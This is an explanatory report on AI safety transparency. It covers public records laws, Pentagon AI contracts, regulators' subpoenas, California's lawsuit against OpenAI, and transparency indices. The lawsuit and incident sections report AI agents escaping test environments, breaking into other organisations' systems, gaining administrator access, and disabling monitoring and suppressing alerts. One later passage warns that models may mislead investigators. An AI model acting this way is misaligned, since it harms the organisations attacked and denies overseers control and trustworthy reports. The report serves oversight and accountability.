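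The security argument is more convincing, particularly for federal records, since *Milner* leaves agencies without a general exemption for dangerous information. California needed its special exemption less, because the catch-all exemption would already have let the Office of Emergency Services withhold instructions for defeating a safeguard if it could show that secrecy clearly served the public better. SB 53 removed the need to show this for both harmless and dangerous paragraphs.

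The case for secrecy is strongest for employees' reports. Only a few people at a company may know about a given problem, so removing a name might not hide who reported it. Employees who expect to be identified may not report problems.

The main drawback of the exemptions is that nobody outside government can check how an agency handled a report. If the Office of Emergency Services received a warning in March and did nothing, and the same fault injured someone in June, a journalist couldn't use the Public Records Act to obtain the warning and prove that the office had it. Legislators and the governor can see reports (CalMatters, 2025), but only those that officials choose to send them.

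The office could choose to release a report, because exemptions from the Public Records Act generally allow agencies to withhold records but do not require them to. The office has little reason to release a report that would expose its own mistake.

SB 53's exemption also has no end date. The federal rule for cooperative research protects an agency's own results for at most five years, and EU exceptions last only as long as the content justifies them. A legislature could let the exemption for incident reports lapse after a few years while still keeping unfixed security flaws and employees' identities confidential. Journalists would then learn what the office had known, though too late to affect how it handled that incident.

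## What records requests and official demands have revealed

Frontier developers don't publish their contracts with the US military, but the Pentagon holds copies, so any member of the public can request them. The Intercept sued the Department of Defense for such records under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. It obtained more than 400 pages about contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and described them in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (8 September 2026).

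Military contracts can contain safety information that system cards leave out, such as how often a customised model may refuse a request and who oversees it once the armed forces are using it.

### Four military contracts

The Pentagon and the four companies signed the original contracts in July 2025. Each was worth up to $200 million and covered prototype AI tools for uses ranging from logistics to combat. The public announcements included few details about the terms.

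Spending databases didn't help much either. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* explains that the Pentagon buys much of its AI through "other transaction agreements", which fall outside the ordinary federal purchasing rules and don't have to appear on the government's main spending website. Another procurement database did list them, but in February 2026 the government began redirecting its visitors to a site that requires an account. The listings included a $3.5 million contract between OpenAI and US Cyber Command that had attracted almost no attention. They also showed that the Pentagon had committed only $2 million under OpenAI's much-publicised $200 million deal.

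Interest in the terms grew after 27 February 2026, when OpenAI agreed to let the military use its models on classified networks. Anthropic had refused a similar deal because the Pentagon would not accept contractual bans on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI described its contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The company said the contract ruled out domestic surveillance and that the department had promised to keep the tools away from its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA).

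Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept (2026) in March that he didn't believe the restriction on intelligence agencies was in the contract. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, so he was not a neutral observer. Outsiders couldn't check whether he was right.

The Intercept doesn't say when it filed its request or its lawsuit. It can't have waited more than about fourteen months for the original contracts, or much more than six months for the amendment dated 27 February.

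All four contracts set up a two-way exchange of information. The Pentagon could brief the companies on its missions and the threats it faced, and give them test datasets for military uses. The companies would brief the Pentagon on how their frontier models performed and how they expected the technology to develop. They would also run exercises to forecast the risks of upcoming models, so that the military could "avoid strategic surprise".

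These forecasts may be the most valuable thing the contracts revealed. Companies usually publish a system card when they release a model, but a forecast can cover models that outsiders don't yet know about. If a company gave the Pentagon a written forecast, anyone could request it, although the Pentagon would probably redact much of it.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that the forecasts the companies have offered so far contain little evidence and favour risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race. The public would need to see any forecast given to the Pentagon to know whether her criticism applies to it.

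The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says that because many military AI systems are proprietary, the Pentagon itself may not have the data it needs to monitor them. In that case, a records request couldn't produce the data either.

The Pentagon redacted many of the pages, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. It removed descriptions of the work it had added as the contracts expanded. In OpenAI's February amendment, it left in a clause that lets OpenAI engineers work inside combatant commands, where they may support military operations directly, but blacked out the entire section called "System Oversight".

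The released documents on Google and xAI contain no oversight section. The Pentagon had not yet released their contracts for classified networks, so it is unclear whether the two companies agreed to less oversight than OpenAI.

The records don't settle Carson's doubt either. OpenAI announced additional surveillance language on 2 March, so a document dated 27 February can't show whether the parties added it. OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans told The Intercept that the signed agreement forbids use for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons and for high-stakes automated decisions. The Intercept reads the deal as allowing any use the government considers legal.

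### "Minimal refusal rates"

The most contested document is P00003, an expanded version of OpenAI's prototype contract. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that the document requires OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defines as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates".

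Developers train commercial models to refuse some requests for safety reasons. The consumer version of ChatGPT, for instance, refused to help The Intercept prioritise targets for drone strikes. The document doesn't specify which refusals the Pentagon wanted to reduce. Khlaaf thinks the phrase probably means a model with few or no safeguards. It could also describe a model that answers a bomb disposal team's questions about explosives, which is a much milder change.

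OpenAI and the Pentagon say the document was a draft. There are reasons to doubt this:

- The request asked only for final, executed contracts and told the Pentagon to leave out drafts.
- None of the released documents carries a draft marking.
- A separate document, which OpenAI and the government both signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded P00003.
- A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the document containing the phrase was the signed contract.

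The lawyer withdrew that confirmation within hours, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, then suggested the document might be a draft but couldn't explain why the department had released it. Days later the lawyer said it was not the final version and promised the correct one, without giving a date.

OpenAI's denial is more categorical than the Pentagon's. Evans said that the department proposed the wording and that OpenAI rejected it and never agreed to such language. Pentagon spokesperson Jacob Bliss said only that the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI, which would still be true if it had been in a contract that the parties have since replaced.

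OpenAI's account is plausible, since several drafts could have had the same number and an official could have picked the wrong file. But the signed document and the lawyer's first answer are evidence against it. Only the executed text can resolve the question, and neither side had supplied it when the article appeared.

A released record proves that an agency held a document, but not that the document took effect. OpenAI itself says the Pentagon asked for a model that would rarely refuse. It is still unclear whether OpenAI agreed to this in writing, and the contract alone couldn't show whether OpenAI built such a model.

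Requesters can guard against this kind of mix-up by asking for the signature page and every document it refers to. In a lawsuit, they can also press the agency to confirm in a sworn statement that the set is complete and final, since an official is more likely to check something before swearing to it.

If the document was a draft, the public learned more from the Pentagon's mistake than it would have from a correct release, because the final contract, as OpenAI describes it, would not have shown the Pentagon's request.

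### Requests that stall

Other requesters have also waited a long time for government records about AI. The ACLU sued the NSA, the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence's office for records on how the NSA uses AI (*Complaint for Injunctive Relief*, 2024). More than a year later, Mealey's *Parties* (2025) reported on two lawsuits over the use of AI at the Pentagon and the NSA, one of them probably the ACLU's. The parties were still negotiating over the requests or partway through handing over documents.

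Civilian agencies can be slow too. The law firm Mintz (2025) describes a complaint alleging that the Department of Housing and Urban Development, the White House budget office and others acknowledged requests about AI in federal rulemaking but missed the legal deadline for answering them.

Sometimes the requester first has to find the right office. In *OSD/JS on Scale AI HQ08452290064*, Cox asked the Pentagon for records of a contract with the AI company Scale AI after the Navy told him the Pentagon should have them. The Pentagon's answer was due on 7 January 2025, but its estimated completion date was 23 April.

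These cases concern the government's own use of AI, so they are weak evidence of how an agency would treat a developer's test results. Holmes's request to NIST for companies' safety reports and Protect Democracy's requests about the federal review of unreleased models are more relevant. An agency that hasn't answered may still be searching or consulting the company, so the lack of an answer doesn't mean it has no records.

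### What officials asked OpenAI for

An attorney general can subpoena a company's internal files, including engineers' messages, test logs and records of incidents the company never reported to any government. The company's response goes to the attorney general, so the public may learn only that the subpoena exists.

On 12 June 2026, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general served OpenAI with a subpoena about its business practices and its effects on users. According to Wall Street Journal reporters who had seen a copy, its subjects include advertising, health data, children, and sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear (cited in Lyn, 2026, *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*). The subpoena came before the Hugging Face breach and was mainly about consumer protection.

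After the breach, a coalition of fifteen states wrote to OpenAI asking for information. The coalition blamed the breach on a failure to test and deploy the technology responsibly, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026). The letter didn't compel an answer, but on 24 August the Alabama Attorney General (2026), a member of the coalition, announced a subpoena over the same events.

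Alabama also published the subpoena's text, which lets outsiders see how the state framed its questions. The Attorney General defined the "July 2026 Intrusion" partly by citing OpenAI's blog post about it. Officials can only ask about incidents they know of, and they learned much about this one from what OpenAI had chosen to publish.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating the whole industry. Singh's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* reports that a senior official confirmed the inquiry on 30 September and said it concerned the dangers that Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories might pose to consumers. The article calls it the first official US enforcement action to look into rogue AI agents, but Alabama issued a subpoena earlier, so it can be the first only at the federal level. Duball's *OpenAI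 faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* describes the FTC and California inquiries as part of a wider increase in regulators' scrutiny of AI companies' cybersecurity.

The European Commission's formal requests of 29 August put more direct pressure on companies, because a developer that ignores such a request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine under the AI Act. The public doesn't know which companies received the requests.

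| Demand | Date in 2026 | What became public |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena from 42 states | 12 June | Its subjects, because a newspaper saw a copy |
| Letter from 15 states | August | The coalition's criticisms of OpenAI |
| Alabama's subpoena | 24 August | The text of the subpoena |
| European Commission's requests | 29 August | Their general subjects |
| FTC inquiry | Confirmed 30 September | Its existence and purpose |
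| California's investigation | From September | OpenAI's count of more than 80 incidents, and the state's account of what it withheld |

A substantial new fact from a company's answers became public in only one of these cases, California's, because the state sued.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

In September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face breach. At the end of that month he served OpenAI with a subpoena that also covered other cybersecurity incidents. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced the subpoena but did not list its questions. OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing information (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

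Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 in San Francisco Superior Court. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) sets out the two claims. The first uses California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and allowed its agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second is that unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that affects a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the testing's potential harm outweighs its social value.

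Neither claim depends on the thresholds in SB 53. So California could sue over a breach that its officials had said OpenAI didn't have to report. But a lawsuit under general business law comes after the damage, and it works only if the attorney general finds out what happened.

#### The 80 incidents

In its complaint against OpenAI, California says the company admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing" (NPR, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). The state says this is more than OpenAI has disclosed publicly or outside researchers have found.

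Bonta has described the total more dramatically, calling the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents" in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. His office has called them cyber incidents. IBTimes UK points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that nobody has independently confirmed 80 cyberattacks. An agent could get out of a test environment without breaking into anything else, so the figure is better evidence of how often OpenAI's controls failed than of how many organisations its agents attacked.

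*California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026), from the small San Francisco outlet Focal News, says the lawsuit claims that OpenAI disclosed only 28 of the more than 80 alleged incidents. If so, the public had not heard about roughly two-thirds of them. NPR and the Associated Press do not report the figure of 28, so it needs checking against the complaint.

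The count of 80 is more credible than most allegations in a lawsuit because the company admitted it against its own interest. However, the public has only the state's description of that admission.

#### What the state says it didn't get

Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* that the state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. In the complaint, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the state alleges that the company's answers contained "just a smattering of publicly available information". The state alleges that the rest was blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders about selected incidents.

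Bonta, California's attorney general, likewise says that OpenAI gave no detailed information about dozens of other incidents, according to *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026). If he is right, his months of investigation produced a count of those incidents but hardly any explanation of them. An attorney general can ask a court to enforce a subpoena, and a lawsuit also lets the state's lawyers demand documents and question employees under oath.

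Among the state's other allegations are that:

- OpenAI promised strict controls and constant oversight while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped
- agents gained administrator-level access to critical parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure
- its models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026
- the company discouraged employees from speaking up about safety

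Much of the complaint comes from OpenAI's own publications. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta cites the company's October disclosure that agents used inside OpenAI could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. He also cites its later research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers' lawyers may conclude that disclosing such findings is legally risky, but publishing only reassuring material would also carry a legal risk, because the state is suing over statements it considers misleading as well.

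#### OpenAI's response

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. NPR's reporting lends this some support, noting that Anthropic and Meta have also found their systems hacking into places they shouldn't have. But that doesn't address the allegation that OpenAI misled the public about its own controls.

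Pusateri also said that OpenAI had made an extensive and transparent effort since the breach to understand how its models behave. He told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. He said it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to do so.

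OpenAI can reasonably argue that it disclosed a lot about the Hugging Face attack. It announced its agents' role on 21 July, the day after it concluded that they were probably responsible, and it had called the attack a "warning shot" before the state sued, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state's complaint about secrecy mostly concerns the other incidents. In the statements these outlets quote, Pusateri doesn't dispute the figure of 80 or explain what happened in those cases.

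#### What the case could make public

California wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The state might count violations differently, such as by treating each misleading statement as a separate violation, but an order to change OpenAI's practices would probably matter more than the penalties.

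No court had ruled on the allegations by the end of November. A trial could make internal test records and employees' testimony public. Before that, OpenAI could ask the judge to seal documents that contain trade secrets or describe unfixed security flaws. The two sides could also settle, in which case the attorney general might learn what happened in the other incidents without the public finding out.

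## How third parties reuse and add to safety information

In November 2026 Public Citizen and three other advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over incidents involving their AI agents. Unlike California's attorney general, the groups can't subpoena a company before they sue it. The opening of Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies instead on news reports, including one about an agent that tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and another about an agent that got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. The groups combine these reports, each about one event at one company, to argue that developers across the industry are losing control of their agents.

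The case may fail early. Private plaintiffs can sue under California's Unfair Competition Law only if they lost money or property because of the conduct, and the defendants will probably argue that these plaintiffs did not.

Most third parties that reuse safety information collect published documents, put them in a common form, compare them with each other and with earlier versions, and publish a finding. A regulator, journalist, customer or judge then has to act on it.

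Putting the information in a common form can be expensive. When American factories had to report their toxic releases, the government published little more than the total pounds of each chemical from each site. *Toward Collaborative Transparency* describes how Bill Pease, a community organiser trained in toxicology, and two computer specialists turned these totals into the Scorecard website, which ranked polluters and let visitors email their representatives in Congress. Scorecard initially cost $1.5 million, with funding from a San Francisco foundation. Its results looked more precise than they were, because a search by zip code returned figures for the whole county.

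### What outsiders need

Readers can compare two versions of a policy only if someone has kept the old one. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities. AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, has a copy of the original "living document" (OpenAI, 2023), so readers don't depend on the company's website for it. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a changed framework, but it doesn't expressly require them to keep the old one online.

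Documents also need to use words in the same way. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the company's legal obligations, includes among severe harms a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A risk that OpenAI calls severe in one document may therefore not count as severe in the other.

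Detailed results in text are easier to check than a chart. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) lists the results of simulated network attacks scenario by scenario, so readers can recalculate the pass rates. OpenAI reports a pass rate of 80 percent for the new model and 47 percent for an earlier one, GPT-5.2 Thinking. The 47 percent counts four scenarios with no result as failures, and without them the rate would be 64 percent. The list also shows that GPT-5.2-Codex solved a scenario called Leaked Token, while OpenAI credits GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in the text underneath. Neither point changes OpenAI's conclusion about the new model, but a reader couldn't have found either from the overall pass rates.

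Reusers also need permission unless the law makes it unnecessary. American copyright law protects wording and charts but not facts such as a test score, and the EU separately protects some databases. An open licence saves a small group from paying a lawyer to find out what it may copy.

### Scoring how much companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they reveal about their main model. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies and scored 13 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

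The index has 100 indicators, and a company earns a point for each one it satisfies. Each indicator has a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of an adequate disclosure. The indicators cover what goes into a model, the model itself and what happens after release. Many have little to do with safety. In the 2025 edition, 34 concern inputs such as data and computing, including 12 on how the company acquired its training data.

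The researchers asked each company to submit a report on its practices, and most did. For six companies, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers gathered the information themselves. They used AI agents to help search, and a person reviewed everything the agents found.

| Edition | Average score | Top score | How the researchers got the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 37 | 54 | Collected public information on 10 companies |
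| 2024 | 58 | 85 | Used reports that 14 companies submitted |
| 2025 | 41 | 95 | Used companies' reports for some and their own searches for six |

Only part of the drop from 58 to 41 in 2025 came from companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, had disclosed its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but no longer did so in 2025. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14. But the researchers had also made significant changes to the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Method also explains much of the rise in 2024, because asking companies for reports prompted them to publish new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each.

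IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these five want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little to gain from a high one. Companies that wrote their own reports and engaged more with the researchers scored considerably higher, so a company can raise its score by assigning staff to do this work.

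A high score is also weak evidence of safety. IBM explains unusually well how it built its model, but it isn't competing to train the most dangerous ones. Someone worried about catastrophic risk would learn more from individual indicators than from the total. For example, none of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. If the test questions were in the training data, a good result may only reflect memorization. The model could then seem more capable of something dangerous, or safer, than it is.

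### Grading how well companies manage risk

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter limits on AI, tries to assess companies' safety in its AI Safety Index. Its staff collect evidence from public documents and a questionnaire to companies. A panel of outside experts then gives each company letter grades in areas such as risk assessment, governance and information sharing.

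The December 2025 edition covered eight companies. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+. No company got better than a D for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.

An expert can mark down a bad plan even if the company has described it in full, which a disclosure score can't do. Anthropic did well by the institute's standards but was in the transparency index's middle group, whose average score was 36. The grades depend on the panel's judgement, though, and the panel sees mostly what companies choose to show it. A company with good safeguards that it keeps secret could get the same grade as one with poor safeguards. Companies with low grades can also easily dismiss them by pointing to the institute's campaigning, although the institute doesn't set the grades.

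### Collecting incidents

The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, lets anyone submit a news article or other public report about harm, or near harm, involving an AI system. Editors review each submission and group reports of the same event under one numbered incident. The database had passed 1,000 incidents by 2025. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, runs a monitor that uses software to find and classify incidents in the news. It can cover far more articles, but with less human checking of each one.

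Both depend heavily on what journalists and researchers find. A database built from news stories can't include incidents that the press hasn't covered, such as some of the more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI admitted to California's attorney general.

The number of recorded incidents also depends on how hard people look for them. After the Hugging Face breach, developers searched their old test logs and reporters looked for similar cases, so a surge of entries in autumn 2026 wouldn't prove that agents had become more dangerous. A long list of incidents at one company also doesn't show that it is careless, unless the database accounts for how much people use its models.

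Totals are even harder to interpret because there is no common definition. In their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other advocacy groups cite reports that companies were investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of cyberattacks and similar events. Anthropic searched more than 140,000 test runs and found three break-ins. Both sets of figures could be right if the larger one includes every unauthorised action by an agent.

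### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Within days The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by failing to follow its own safety framework. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the case could become the law's first test.

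GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity. The company had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable but couldn't rule it out. The dispute is about whether a High rating alone required safeguards against misalignment, or whether the model also had to have "long-range autonomy". OpenAI defines this as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

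| Question | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | System card, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When must OpenAI have misalignment safeguards? | For large-scale internal deployment of a model with High cyber capability | When High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy |
| Where does the autonomy condition appear? | In the description of the risk, but not in the list of safeguards | In a note that calls the framework's wording ambiguous |
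| Does the model have long-range autonomy? | Not applicable | OpenAI has no evidence that it does, but also no robust test |
| What protects internal use? | Safeguards that meet OpenAI's High standard | Monitoring after the fact, which OpenAI says would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment |

The Midas Project's reading fits the list of safeguards better. The list limits the safeguards against misuse to "external deployment", so its drafters could also have added a condition about autonomy, but they didn't. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, had already said that High cyber capability would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment.

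Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him, but OpenAI has a better case than that suggests. The framework calls the safeguards "risk-specific", and the ones against misalignment seem to address the specific risk that a model might get past OpenAI's own sandboxes and monitoring. The framework describes that risk as arising in conjunction with long-range autonomy.

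Another passage supports OpenAI. Under long-range autonomy, the framework calls for a misalignment safeguards report if a model is rated High in any tracked category. Without an autonomy condition, this would have applied to the earlier GPT-5 models that OpenAI had already rated High for biology, which the company probably didn't intend.

#### The missing test for autonomy

Even on OpenAI's reading, somebody has to decide whether the model has long-range autonomy. To decide this, the company relied on its own experts' judgement and on proxy tests such as TerminalBench, which measures how well a model works at a computer's command line. It gave the model a High cyber rating because it couldn't rule out that level of capability, but it didn't take the same precaution with autonomy.

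The evidence in the system card is mixed. OpenAI wrote that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and the government's testing centre, CAISI, saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. But the model solved none of the challenges when Irregular, an AI security company, tested it on multi-stage attacks. The Midas Project argues that OpenAI can't show the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks alone.

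A change between the framework's two versions helps explain the gap. In the first version, autonomy was one of the categories for which OpenAI set capability thresholds. The second version split up that category and moved long-range autonomy to a list of "research categories", because OpenAI thought it didn't yet understand the risk well enough. Long-range autonomy was therefore left without a threshold to measure it against, even though safeguards might depend on it.

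#### OpenAI's reply and the state's response

OpenAI told Nolan that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It said the model had gone through OpenAI's full testing and governance process and had not shown long-range autonomy. In the system card, it promised to clarify its intended meaning in future versions of the framework. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

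It is also uncertain which document SB 53 makes binding. The Frontier Governance Framework states that it is OpenAI's framework under the California law and that the Preparedness Framework may go beyond legal requirements. It is unclear whether the newer Frontier Governance Framework was in force in February. If it was, departing from the Preparedness Framework wouldn't by itself have broken the duty to follow the statutory framework, although a misleading statement about catastrophic risk could still have been illegal.

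A watchdog would find less to enforce in the newer document because its sections on risk levels and mitigations promise "appropriate" measures without tying safeguards against misalignment to a particular level of cyber capability.

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) argued in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* that the framework doesn't guarantee any particular practice for reducing risk. For example, OpenAI's leaders can reject the recommendations of the company's safety advisers. This criticism could help OpenAI in court, because if the framework guarantees no particular practice, it is hard to show that the company breached it.

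The attorney general's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. It doesn't appear to have announced a finding or penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex by the end of November. The California Department of Justice filed a lawsuit that month, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, but it was about the Hugging Face attack.

That attack came from experimental models that OpenAI was testing internally, five months after The Midas Project complained about safeguards for internal use. The attack makes the disputed line in the framework look much less like a technicality, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its framework in February, because the models were different.

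#### How the story changed as others copied it

Nolan reported an allegation but did not mention a formal filing. *OpenAI faces California AI safety law scrutiny* (2026), an article on a small website, refers to a complaint "filed by The Midas Project". It also attributes one of Nolan's own sentences to a spokesperson for the group.

*California's AI Safety Law Gets Its First Test Case* is worse. It describes a "Safety Board" and fines of up to $25 million per violation, but SB 53 creates no such board and caps penalties at $1 million. Someone compiling a database could mistake the two articles for independent confirmation of the original story.

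Corrections spread less widely than errors. Nolan's article was updated the day it appeared with a headline making clear that OpenAI disputed the claim, but an outsider who had already copied the old headline would have had to revisit the article to notice. Linking each entry to the original documents and keeping a public list of corrections both help. Checking every entry by hand, as Wan and colleagues did with their agents' findings, is safer but much slower.

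### Reports from members of the public

Outsiders can also supply facts that developers don't have or haven't disclosed. KQED reported that Hugging Face shut down the July intrusion on its own. According to the state's complaint, OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack.

Under SB 53, members of the public can report critical safety incidents through the same portal as developers. They too must explain why the event qualifies, which is difficult for an outsider. A hospital administrator who finds an unknown AI agent in the hospital's network may not know who built it, let alone whether it deceived its developer. California's Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. A person who files a report has no right to learn what the office did with it.

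People can also report incidents to the attorney general's office. When the California Department of Justice announced its subpoena to OpenAI, it invited anyone with information about that case or "any similar cybersecurity incidents or risks" to use its online form. Reports made through the form don't have to meet SB 53's definition, so the form is probably the better choice for most people who see an agent break into something.

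People can also complain to the developer. OpenAI lists support tickets, external reporting forms and notifications from the press among the ways it might detect an incident. But the company then decides whether to tell a government.

#### The Citizens and Technology Lab's proposal

In October 2026 Matias and Zhang called for independent incident reporting in a memo for the Citizens and Technology Lab, a research group at Cornell University. They were responding to New York's RAISE Act, which they consider an important step but too narrow. They propose covering the whole supply chain, making reporting easier and changing which systems regulators watch. Their risk criteria would include how autonomously a system acts, where people use it and which tools it can operate, whereas thresholds based on computing power can't account for agents.

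The number of agents supports this argument somewhat. By early 2026, developers had released hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools, and half of the downloaded ones could operate in unconstrained environments. A small business that gave a modest model access to its email and bank account could cause a serious incident with no frontier developer involved.

Matias and Zhang also want common standards for reporting and analysing incidents. They argue that transparency efforts will be unreliable without such standards. They warn that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour, gives models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators. If they are right, an investigator shouldn't rely on an agent's explanation of what it did and would need logs that the agent couldn't alter.

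An independent reporting system could receive reports that developers would rather not file, and it could reveal the same failure at several companies. Confirming what happened would still be difficult if the companies refused to share their logs. The system would also attract mistaken and malicious reports, so it would need paid investigators as well as an online form.

### Who pays for the work

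Compiling public information takes much more work than reading the results. The 2025 transparency index took Wan and colleagues a year. Incident databases need editors every week, even when no recent scandal has interested donors.

AI companies want to hire the people who are qualified to do this work. Kevin Klyman, one of the index's main authors, took a job at Google in October 2025. The team had already finalised the scores, Klyman stopped working on the project, and a colleague reviewed his contributions. The team rightly disclosed all this, but a small project can't easily replace someone who knows how it scored companies last time.

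A wealthy sponsor can keep a project going but also hurt its reputation. Critics disputed Scorecard's risk rankings partly because an environmental advocacy group ran the site. Funding from AI companies would create a more obvious conflict of interest, and a government grant could end after an election.

Illinois's requirement for machine-readable summaries should reduce some of the copying work from 2027. But it won't fund the work of producing the index again the following year, which is needed to detect when a company stops publishing something, as AI21 Labs did with its energy figures.

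## Research access and outside investigation

In mid-2025 Anthropic ran some of its own safety tests on four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and o3. It used OpenAI's API, the interface developers use to send requests to a model. Anthropic couldn't read the models' private reasoning, so it left out the tests that rely on it. It also had fuller access to its own models and more experience with them, so it reported broad impressions instead of precise comparisons.

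Anthropic had the skill and money to test OpenAI's models, but what it could establish still depended on the access OpenAI gave it. Almost everyone who tests frontier models from outside depends on the developer in the same way.

### What each level of access can show

Researchers with only customer access to a model can show that the released product does something harmful, and others can repeat the test while that version stays available. Showing that a model is safe is much harder. If it refuses to help with a weapon, researchers can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge, the developer trained it to refuse, or a separate filter blocked the answer.

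Testers with early access examine a model before release, when the developer can still fix a problem or delay the launch. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes such assessments as a way to confirm the company's safety claims or add evidence to them. According to a summary by the marketing company Stan Ventures, testers get early checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) and sometimes the model's reasoning. The developer may keep training the model after the test, so the results may not hold for the version it releases.

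A developer can also reduce the safeguards, for instance by switching off the filters, so that testers can measure what the model could do for someone who bypassed them. Testers learn little from this about how the public product normally behaves. The tests can also go wrong. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that its models had acted outside the intended boundaries of cybersecurity tests run by two outside partners. One incident involved the UK AI Security Institute.

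Outsiders need access to a developer's internal records and staff to check what it says about its own conduct. METR (2026) received an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR's later *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and written answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark where its conclusions depend on evidence the public can't see, so readers know what they are taking on trust.

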